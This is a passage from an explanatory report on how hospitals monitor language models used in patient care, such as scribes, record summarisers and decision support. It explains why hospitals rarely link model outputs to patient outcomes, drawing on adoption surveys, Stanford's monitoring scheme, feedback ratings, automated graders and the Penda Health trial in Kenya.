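# Monitoring language models in patient care: why their outputs are rarely linked to patient outcomes

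## Language models in patient care and what an outcome measure is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write responses to what a user types or says. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. In the past few years, hospitals and clinics have started using these models to draft clinical notes, answer patients' messages, summarise records and advise clinicians. Most check whether the text is accurate and whether staff use it, but few look at what happens to the patients afterwards. To help explain why, this section describes what the tools do, how text can affect someone's health, and how researchers measure that effect.

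### The tools and how widely hospitals use them

The most common tool is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The industry also calls this ambient documentation. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a clinic's or hospital's patient records. Other tools draft replies to messages that patients send through a portal, the website or app attached to the record. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an analysis in which the number of these messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025.

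Models also summarize long records, for instance when one nurse hands a patient over to the next. In clinical decision support, software gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Older versions follow fixed rules, such as showing an alert when two drugs interact badly. With a language model, a doctor can ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer in prose. In patient-facing chat, the patient reads the model's answer with no clinician in between.

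Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) give the fullest count for the United States in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025 and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes language models. The American Medical Association surveyed individual doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 72% reported using at least one AI tool in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The categories in the two surveys match only roughly.

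| Use | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | 73% (AI scribes) | 28% (notes, charts and billing codes) |
| Clinical decision support | 54% (language models or older kinds of AI) | 17% (help with diagnosis) |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) |
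| Summarising records | 33% for nursing handovers, 26% for transfers between places of care | 28% |
| Patient-facing chat | 32% | no figure |

A hospital counts as a user if it applies a tool anywhere, even in a single department, which is one reason the hospital figures are so much higher. Neither survey gives the share of visits that involved a model. Adoption has still grown quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems in 2024. By the same measure, the figure was 61% in 2025.

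Figures from late 2026 are less detailed. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey published in November by Doximity, an online network for doctors. More than half of physicians said they used AI daily, and they increasingly used it for clinical questions as well as paperwork. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a much lower figure. It shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late September and early October, up from 18.1% the previous November. The bureau reworded its question between those dates, and its figure includes social services as well as medical businesses. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults do not know whether anyone has used AI in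 their care.

Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with generative AI in 2025, 85% had some from an outside developer and 61% had some from the company that supplies their record system. Epic is the largest such company, and 53% of the hospitals use its software. In August 2026 Epic's new tool for outpatient visits, which draws on the patient's record, went live at its first customer, Ochsner Health in Louisiana (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). The same month Abridge extended its decision support to clinicians across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*). In December OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free integration of its decision support with their records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

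AI laboratories launched their own health products in 2026. In January, Anthropic released a version of Claude for hospitals, providers and consumers that complies with HIPAA, the US law on health data privacy (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push*, 2026). Elation Health, which makes record systems, built Claude into its product at about the same time (HLTH, *OpenAI and Anthropic Spotlight Governance Risks as Generative AI Enters Healthcare*, 2026). OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare in January and ChatGPT for Clinicians in April (Fierce Healthcare, *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*).

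On 1 September, OpenAI added a direct connection from ChatGPT to Epic records, which it announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). A clinician can now ask ChatGPT what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only, so it cannot update records, place orders or message patients, and clinicians remain responsible for decisions. Anthropic's health lead, Syed Mohiuddin, made a similar distinction in November. In *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, Deans (2026) reports his view that AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting for patients would require more complete records and stronger validation.

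### One visit, from the model's input to the patient's health

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid gathers in the legs and lungs. Her doctor has prescribed furosemide, a tablet that makes the body pass the extra fluid as urine. At a clinic visit, with an AI scribe running, she tells him that her ankles have swollen and that she stopped the tablets three weeks ago because they kept her up all night. He advises her to start them again and take them in the morning.

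The model's input is the recording and whatever the scribe draws from her record. Its output is a draft note, which describes the swelling correctly but records her as having taken furosemide throughout, because the drug is on the old medication list. The doctor is running late and signs the note without correcting it. A week later, a colleague covering for him reads that her ankles swelled despite the tablets and doubles the dose. The patient loses too much fluid, gets dizzy on standing, falls, and spends four days in hospital.

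| Link in the chain | In this visit | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | The recording and the old medication list | Sound quality, outdated entries, which version of the model ran |
| Model's output | The draft note | Errors, omissions, invented statements, a reviewer's rating |
| Clinician's edit or decision | The doctor signs without correcting | Share of drafts used, amount of editing, time spent |
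| Care given | The colleague doubles the dose | Tests ordered, doses against the guideline, time to treatment |
| Patient outcome | Dizziness, a fall, four days in hospital | Symptom scores, complications, admissions, deaths |

A patient outcome is what happens to the patient's health, in this case the dizziness, the fall and the hospital stay. A process measure describes the care she received, such as whether anyone ordered a blood test to check her kidneys after the dose went up. A proxy measure stands in for a patient outcome that is harder to measure. Reviewers' ratings of a sample of notes are a proxy if the hospital takes good ratings as a sign that patients are doing well. A process measure can also be a proxy if someone uses it to stand in for an outcome.

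OpenAI's announcement of the Epic connection, for example, reports that physicians rated ChatGPT's answers in 27 clinical uses, including medication review and handover summaries, and judged 99.1% of the answers safe across 4,363 ratings. These ratings assess the text of the answers, and OpenAI itself describes the evaluations as measuring how ChatGPT works with healthcare context. Learning what happened to patients whose clinicians relied on such answers would require further data.

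Published studies have measured different things, from clinicians' decisions to patients' health. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched the literature up to April 2025 and found four studies of language models used in live care. In a study of drafted replies to patients, clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, which is a measure of their decisions. In another, outpatients rated their satisfaction with a reception service that paired nurses with a chatbot. Satisfaction matters to patients but does not measure their health. A study of group therapy for depression and anxiety, with 244 patients, did measure a health outcome, using standard symptom questionnaires to see who had recovered.

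Measures near the start of the chain are easy to collect and can be clearly attributed to the model. Those near the end matter more, but many other things affect them. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, write that any trial has to balance the two, and give death rates as an example of a measure that has great clinical meaning but many possible causes. In the invented visit, the colleague might have telephoned the patient and found the error, in which case a bad note would have done no harm. The patient might also have stopped her tablets again and ended up in hospital even if the note had been perfect.

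### Tests before release, monitoring and trials

A developer or hospital can test a model before it goes into use, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Early medical benchmarks consisted of examination questions; a later one, MedHELM, covers 121 clinical tasks. A hospital can also run the model on current patients and store its outputs without showing them to anyone who gives care. These tests can catch a poor model early, but they cannot show what clinicians will do with its answers, because no clinician is acting on them yet.

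Monitoring lasts for as long as the tool is in use. Output monitoring means routinely checking the text the model produces, through staff feedback, sample reviews or software. One purpose is to catch drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance, which can follow a new version of the model or a new kind of patient. Hospitals can also monitor patient outcomes if they link their records of the model's use to later events in patients' charts. But a rise in admissions after a tool is introduced does not by itself show that the tool caused it, because the hospital cannot see what would have happened without the tool.

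A trial supplies that comparison: researchers give the tool to some patients or clinicians but not others, then compare the results. Outcome-linked evaluation is any evaluation, whether monitoring or a trial, that connects a model's outputs, or access to the model, to the later outcomes of the patients concerned.

### How a trial separates the tool from other causes

Suppose a clinic lets its doctors choose whether to use the scribe, and the patients of those who choose it go into hospital less often. The scribe may be the reason, or the doctors who chose it may have had younger, healthier patients. The second explanation is an example of confounding, in which the compared groups differ in something other than the model that also affects the outcome. Randomisation addresses this by using chance to determine who gets the tool. In a large enough trial, the groups will then be similar in age,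 illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded.

Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 80 patients are admitted to hospital with the scribe and 100 without it. The odds are 80/920, or 0.087, with the scribe and 100/900, or 0.111, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 means fewer admissions with the scribe. For rare events the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, which here is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80. For common events the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. If the risk falls from 50% to 40%, the ratio of risks is again 0.80 but the odds ratio is 0.67.

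Chance alone could produce some gap between 80 and 100, so researchers add a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. In the imaginary trial, the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.06. It includes 1, so even with 2,000 patients and a fifth fewer admissions, researchers cannot rule out that the scribe has no effect. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.71 and 0.86.

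Measures of staff time need far fewer people. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which the use of AI scribes was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 17.7 minutes, well above zero.

Randomising individual patients rarely suits trials of language models. A doctor who uses an AI scribe with some patients may keep the habits it has taught her when she sees patients in the group without it. McKinney and colleagues note that trials therefore randomise clinicians or institutions. This design, usually called a cluster-randomised trial, assigns groups, such as all patients of one clinician, to each arm.

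A trial that randomizes doctors instead of patients needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes and each extra one adds less information than a patient of another doctor would. The number of patients must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 patients per doctor and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs about twice as many patients.

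### Why free text is harder to score than a prediction

Hospitals used AI long before language models, mostly as risk predictors. In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used one to estimate inpatients' risks, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital can compare each patient's predicted risk with whether the patient later developed sepsis. With enough patients, it can calculate how many cases the software caught, how many alarms were false, and whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% developed sepsis. A good warning may complicate the comparison by leading to treatment that prevents sepsis, but the hospital still knows which outcome to look up because the software predicts a specific one.

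A clinical note has no such counterpart. Two doctors would write different notes on the visit by the woman with heart failure, and both could be right. Older scoring software counts the short runs of words that a draft shares with a reference version, so it can give a correct sentence a low score because its wording differs. Newer methods compare meanings by turning text into lists of numbers, but McKinney and colleagues warn that they can miss negations and figures. "She takes furosemide" and "she no longer takes furosemide" may be scored as nearly identical. The model may also produce a different note when run again on the same recording, so one good result does not show that the next will be good.

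The remaining option is for people or other models to judge the output. Clinicians can score notes against a list of criteria. McKinney and colleagues call human review within the clinical workflow the gold standard, though it is slow and reviewers may disagree. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's output, can score far more text, but it can favour output from models of its own family, so people need to check a sample of its scores.

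One model may also do many jobs. The same ChatGPT workspace can summarise a chart, review a medication list and prepare a handover. An average score across all of these jobs can hide a weakness in one. Each job would also need its own patient outcome. A poor medication review might lead to a drug reaction, while a poor handover might lead to a missed test result that is discovered months later in another clinic.

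## What hospitals measure once a language model is in use

Hospitals collect plenty of information about their language models, including how often the software fails, how many staff open it and what staff think of its answers, but they seldom record how the patients fared.

### How often researchers measure patient outcomes

Artsi and colleagues found four live deployments by April 2025, and researchers measured whether patients recovered in only one, which was in group therapy. A team at a Chinese hospital measured how quickly and accurately a model copied data out of records. Researchers counted repeated questions in a trial of a reception service with 2,164 outpatients, and others measured clinicians' workload and exhaustion in a study of drafted replies. Artsi and colleagues relied on search phrases such as "real world application", so they may have missed some deployments.

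*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of any clinical AI after its development. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to 28 February 2026, found 1,214 records and kept 18 studies, many of them about software that reads medical images. Two studies tested language models in radiology, and the review classes both as safety research before deployment, not as monitoring of a tool in use. The search did not cover preprints or hospitals' own reports, which may contain some monitoring results.

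Even tests before release rarely use real patients' data. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review in which only 5% of 519 studies used such data.

Researchers have mostly studied how AI scribes affect doctors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) summarises that work. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, more than 7,000 physicians had access to a scribe that saved an estimated 15,700 hours of documentation, or about a minute per visit. Of the doctors who answered a survey there, 84% felt that the scribe helped them connect with patients. As of late 2025, Griot and colleagues knew of no study that measured how scribes affect clinical outcomes or error rates.

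Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made the same complaint about clinical AI in general in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that most research tests algorithms on past or tightly controlled data, and that funders may reward novelty over evidence of clinical benefit. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Wiens says researchers often ask whether clinicians find a tool helpful but not whether patients benefit. She and Goldenberg make this argument without counting studies, and it covers everything from X-ray software to scribes.

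### Where the figure of 65% comes from

A figure of about 65% often appears in discussions of how hospitals check their AI. It could come from either of two sources, which measure different things.

A study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% tested those models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. The paper *Moving beyond the benchmarks* wrongly describes all 2,425 hospitals in the survey as users of predictive models.

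The other source is the association's 2024 survey. Everson and colleagues found that 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They counted a somewhat smaller group of hospitals and found that 71% had done so.

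| What hospitals reported about predictive AI | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Used it | 65% | 71% (Chang and colleagues) |
| Checked its accuracy on their own data | 61% of users | 82% of users, for at least some models (Chang and colleagues) |
| Checked most or all models for accuracy | 63% of users (Chang and colleagues) | 66% of users (Everson and colleagues) or 71% (Chang and colleagues) |
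| Monitored most or all models after introducing them | Not in the survey | 53% of users (Everson and colleagues) or 58% (Chang and colleagues) |

None of these figures is about language models, because the evaluation questions covered only predictive software. In 2024, 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored even this older technology after introducing it.

The surveys give an indirect reason for concern. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that used predictive models but did not check most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them once in use. In 2024, 28% of those hospitals already had a language model in their record system. Any that had no routine for checking and monitoring predictive models probably had little to build on for language models.

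Interviews suggest that hospitals that monitor AI often do so informally. Most institutions in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything", and that the centre then began with an annual check. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI tools used in radiology also lack robust performance monitoring. Those tools analyse images, so the finding shows a weakness in hospitals' oversight of AI but does not measure their oversight of language models.

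### Stanford's three-part scheme

In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), Stanford Health Care in California details how it monitors generative AI. Its scheme has three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs without faults, performance covers whether its output stays accurate as medical practice and records change, and impact covers whether it continues to bring "benefit to clinicians and patients".

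*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to ChatEHR, Stanford's system for running language models on a patient's full record. ChatEHR has seven "automations" that each carry out a fixed task on many records, such as looking for inpatients who might suit hospice care. It also has a chat window in which a clinician can ask anything about one patient. Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and 1,075 people had completed training and become routine users by the time Shah and colleagues wrote the paper.

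| Part of the scheme | Hospice automation | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, delays | Response times, errors, daily users |
| Performance | 81% of clinicians' feedback agreed with the model | Two-thirds of ratings positive; 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
| Impact | 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed went on to a hospice referral | Pattern of use; about $0.16 per query |

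A referral is a process measure. It shows that someone acted on the model's suggestion, but not whether the patient had less pain or spent their last weeks where they wanted to be. The 20% is also hard to interpret on its own, because the other patients may have declined hospice, died before a referral or not yet been ill enough.

Another automation at Stanford comes closer to a patient outcome because it searches records for infections after surgery. Stanford measures its performance by how often a trained reviewer agrees that a flagged patient had an infection. The target is only 10%, because Stanford designed the tool to miss few infections, even if that meant many false alarms. This measure shows how well the tool finds infections. To learn whether patients benefit, the hospital would have to check whether infections became rarer or less severe after staff began using it.

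The definition of impact therefore includes patients, but the impact measures that Shah and colleagues report do not include patient outcomes. They list the actions staff take, workload, usage and running costs. They say that their estimate of the chat window's value leaves out the benefit to patients. They estimated that it saves 50 hours a day, based on about 100 people asking three questions each and an assumed ten minutes of searching saved per question. In *Trust but verify*, a talk about the same system, Keyes (2025) names good patient care as the goal and says that the team tracks "process measures and KPIs" (key performance indicators) to see whether a tool serves it.

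The nearest thing to evidence of patient benefit is an anecdote, which Shah and colleagues offer as an example of value that is hard to quantify. Pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a patient's lymph node sample without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside the hospital, and the pathologists used it to identify a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. A definite diagnosis can change treatment, so this may well have mattered a great deal.

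### Uptime, errors and usage

Hospitals monitor uptime and errors through the software's log, which records each request, how long it took and any error code. They use it to keep a running count of failures and delays. Stanford's automations completed more than 7,500 jobs with few errors, and its chat window answered most questions in under 20 seconds, although answers could take 50 seconds when the record was long.

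A log of this kind can miss a wrong answer that arrives on time. Doctors at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, found an example during a pilot of an assistant that answers questions about a patient's record. One of them noticed that the assistant apparently had access to imaging reports but not pathology reports. The hospital's software had failed to index some pathology results correctly, so the model answered without them. Stanford tries to catch such gaps by periodically re-extracting the records of a fixed set of patients and comparing them with the original versions.

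Usage figures come from the same logs. The Brussels hospital runs its assistant on its own servers with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. After the pilot, the hospital offered the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them came back at least once a week. Users wanted a specific piece of information in 37% of conversations, a summary in 27%, help writing notes in 21% and clinical decision support in 11%.

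Usage figures like these can show that a tool fits into people's work, but not whether it helps or is just convenient. A doctor who trusts a misleading summary will open the next one as readily as if the first had been accurate. The breakdown by task is also approximate, because software sorts the queries. When clinicians at Stanford checked 100 queries, they agreed with the medical task the software had assigned about 74% of the time.

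Some hospitals report changes in how much of their work staff complete. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports that one hospital's emergency department completed 92.7% of its discharge summaries in April and May 2024 and 98.0% a year later, after it had introduced a drafting tool. The increase matters because a missing summary can harm a patient whose next doctor needs it. However, completion rates do not show whether the extra summaries were correct, and other changes during the year could have contributed to the increase.

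In Brussels, Griot and colleagues chose not to measure clinical outcomes or time saved. They argue that doing so would have required a controlled study, which they considered inappropriate for a first deployment. Their argument is reasonable for a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, but less convincing for a tool with more than a thousand users.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chat tools let the user click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and some ask for a reason. The hospital learns what percentage of ratings were positive and what users complained about. At Stanford, the positive percentage ranged from 73% for summaries of a patient's history to 96% for questions about what was delaying a patient's discharge.

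Few users rate answers, and fewer do so once a tool becomes routine. During the Brussels pilot, the physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. In the five months of hospital-wide use, staff rated fewer than 1% of answers, leaving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot volunteers were unusually keen and knew they were being observed, and point out that clinicians on a busy ward have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. They conclude that hospitals cannot supervise a tool at this scale through voluntary ratings, and propose sampling conversations or using a second model to detect unsafe answers.

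Staff who rate a model's answers are not typical of those who use it. In the record-based chat tool that Unell and colleagues studied at an academic medical centre, staff rated 1.6% of interactions (1,196 of 74,729). Registered nurses rated answers much more readily than trainee doctors, who used the tool often but gave little feedback, so a hospital that relied on the ratings would hear less from some of its heaviest users.

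Ratings also depend on both the accuracy of the answer and the preferences of the rater. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians complained of false statements and missing clinical detail. Unell and colleagues think the nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary. But with so few ratings, the difference may also be because the two groups asked about different patients.

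The comments from Brussels show that ratings match errors only loosely. One doctor gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had transcribed a surgical procedure inaccurately. Another marked an answer as a hallucination, a statement made up by the model, because it said the team was considering palliative care. The team was considering it, but nobody had written it down.

Patients could in principle report problems that staff overlook, as they and their families have traditionally done with other safety failures. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), from a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that this is harder with AI because the tools are often invisible to patients. After her fall, the woman in the invented heart failure visit would not know that a model had drafted the note.

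### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Since most answers get no rating, Unell and colleagues tried to predict the missing ratings. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate, before the language model answered, how likely the user was to reject the answer with a thumbs-down. Its inputs were the wording of the query, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. After removing follow-up questions and incomplete entries, they had 878 rated queries. They trained the predictor on the earliest queries and tested it on 19 weeks of new ones, adding each week's ratings to the training data before testing the next week.

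A predictor of which answers would be rejected had a reported AUROC of 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767). AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen rejected answer than to a randomly chosen accepted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was about 0.62 when the predictor used only the wording of the query, so knowing who was asking and from which department helped considerably.

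A hospital could use such a predictor to withhold an answer or attach a warning. Either use requires a cut-off. Users had rejected 168 of the 427 rated queries in the test data.

| Cut-off | Queries flagged | Rejections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 of 168 | 3 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 of 168 | 125 |
| Loose | 415 | 167 of 168 | 248 |

When the strict setting flags a query, it is almost always right, but it misses 87% of rejections. The loose setting catches nearly all of them but flags 97% of queries, so staff would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Unell and colleagues suggest using the loose setting for mild measures, such as extra automatic checks, where a false alarm does little harm.

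The predictor could help a hospital find departments that the tool serves badly. But it is trained only on ratings from people who chose to leave one, and it predicts their dissatisfaction. A wrong but persuasive answer would count as a success if the user accepted it.

### Edits and agreement

When a model drafts text for a clinician to sign, the hospital can compare the draft with the final version to measure what share of drafts clinicians use and how much they edit them. This takes no extra work from staff, so it covers far more of the model's output than ratings do.

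In the study of drafted replies that Artsi and colleagues reviewed, the model wrote a draft for 75% of patients' messages, and clinicians used a fifth of the drafts. Time spent on messages did not change significantly, but clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion. Willingness to recommend the tool, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 71 among clinical pharmacists in primary care and −60 among primary care nurses, a difference that a hospital-wide average would have hidden.

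Heavy editing may mean that a draft contained errors, or only that the doctor prefers a different style. Light editing is even harder to interpret. In the heart failure example, the doctor signed a false statement about furosemide without changing a word, so the note would look perfect by this measure.

When a model makes recommendations, hospitals can record how often clinicians agree with them. Keyes describes a Stanford tool that suggests which patients should see a specialist and cites evidence from the chart. A clinician reads the suggestion and decides whether to refer the patient, and the team tracks how often clinicians disagree with the tool. If disagreement rises, data scientists look for a cause, such as a change in how staff write their notes or a prompt that needs revision.

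This is a good way to spot drift, and it fits into work clinicians have to do anyway. But the clinician sees the model's reasoning before deciding, so the decision is not an independent check. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that people may miss errors because of automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and may lose skill by relying on the machine. Rising agreement could then mean either that the model had improved or that clinicians had stopped looking closely. Also, if clinicians see only the patients the model has flagged, nobody records a disagreement about the patients it missed.

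### Expert review of a sample

In expert review, clinicians assess a sample of outputs using the records behind them and a list of criteria, then return scores or a list of errors. According to *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewers may check facts and citations, compare the text with the patient's own information and judge how serious a mistake could be. Judging seriousness is particularly useful because a wrong dose is more likely than a wrong appointment date to put someone in hospital, even though each counts as one error.

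Two early Stanford pilots used such reviews. In one, a model summarised the histories of 29 patients before their visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and reviewers judged two-thirds of the summaries usable. In the other, a model drafted summaries of nurses' shifts. Six nurses assessed these for correctness, completeness, conciseness and possible harm, and only one in eight was usable. That was enough to show that the second tool was not ready, even without data on patient outcomes.

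The main limits on clinician review are time and money. Asked how to do it at scale, Keyes said of clinicians' hourly rates that "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". Small samples also tend to miss rare errors. If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 notes has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

For each automation at Stanford, clinicians label a set of real cases once, and the team reuses those labels for testing whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model. A hospital that rents a model does not control when it changes. The method works much better for a fixed task with a correct answer than for a chat window, where Shah and colleagues counted 849 clusters of medical tasks and found that only half of the 20 most common clusters matched tasks in the MedHELM benchmark.

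### Automated graders

Stanford's automated grader for summaries from the chat window breaks the text into separate claims. For instance, it would split "this patient came to the neurology clinic for a headache" into one claim about the headache and another about the clinic. A language model then compares each claim with the patient's record and marks it as supported or unsupported. The team can then compare the rate of unsupported claims across models and over time.

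Shah and colleagues applied this to 719 summaries from September to December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. An average of 0.73 were hallucinations, which they define as statements with no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half the summaries contained no more than one unsupported claim. The average in the July pilot had been 2.49. People who reviewed errors from the pilot by hand mostly found muddled sequences of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and wrong inferences about the plan of care.

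In August 2025 the grading showed that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, was hallucinating much more than the other models in use at Stanford, and Keyes reports that the team advised replacing it.

The method checks only the claims a summary contains, so it cannot detect that an important fact is missing. In the Brussels pilot, omission was the most common reason doctors gave for a negative rating, in 6 of 16 cases. The average also gives a trivial error the same weight as a dangerous one.

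A grader that relies on the record will also repeat the record's mistakes. The old medication list in the heart failure example included furosemide, so a grader with only the chart would mark the false statement that the patient was taking it as supported. It would need the recording of the visit to find the error. The same grader would count the true remark about palliative care in Brussels as a hallucination because the chart did not mention it.

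*Large language models require a new form of oversight* says that hospitals still have to investigate with their clinicians whether automated graders are feasible.

### The case for output monitoring

Monitoring a model's outputs gives results sooner than waiting for patient outcomes. A hospital can grade this week's summaries next week, while a missed diagnosis may take months to come to light. Output monitoring also needs far fewer cases than a trial. If most shift summaries are unusable, grading a few dozen is enough to show it.

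Monitoring logs, edits and samples of answers is also cheaper than measuring patient outcomes. Logs and edits accumulate as staff work, and a large hospital should be able to afford to run a second model over a sample of answers, with queries at about 16 cents each. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that evaluating AI by outcomes such as deaths or readmissions takes a lot of time, data integration and analytical expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor comprehensively.

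The results also point to problems the hospital can fix. Engineers can repair the index if a summary leaves out pathology reports, and the hospital can switch models if one invents more information than another. Staff could not tell from a rise in readmissions which of these changes to make. A hospital that knows its software is recording the wrong drugs should correct it at once, without waiting to measure how many patients are harmed.

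These are good reasons to monitor outputs in every hospital that uses a language model. They are strongest for text that almost any clinician would agree is wrong. They are weaker when a hospital uses a small improvement in ratings or error counts as evidence that patients are better off, because that inference holds only if the scores predict outcomes.

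## Whether better-rated outputs lead to better patient outcomes

To test whether quality ratings predict outcomes, researchers need to collect both in the same study, and few have done so. The largest attempts were two studies of the same tool in 2025 at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In both, doctors who reviewed the records gave higher ratings to care delivered with the tool, but patients did not clearly do better.

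### The first Penda study

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training followed by a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer still makes every decision. Each time the officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model and shows a coloured signal about three seconds later. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the officer may open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

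Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the visits of 57 officers who had the tool with those of 49 who did not. It reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, and almost all the authors work for Penda or OpenAI.

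A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits from 1 to 5, without knowing which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The results below cover visits from 1 March onwards.

| What the doctors rated | Reduction in errors with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
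| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

In the first month, when officers left many red warnings unresolved, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then began coaching officers and showing them how they ranked against colleagues, and the reduction in errors grew.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Similar shares of both groups had gone to a pharmacist, visited another clinic or come back to Penda unexpectedly. Korom and colleagues call these results exploratory because about 60% of patients did not respond.

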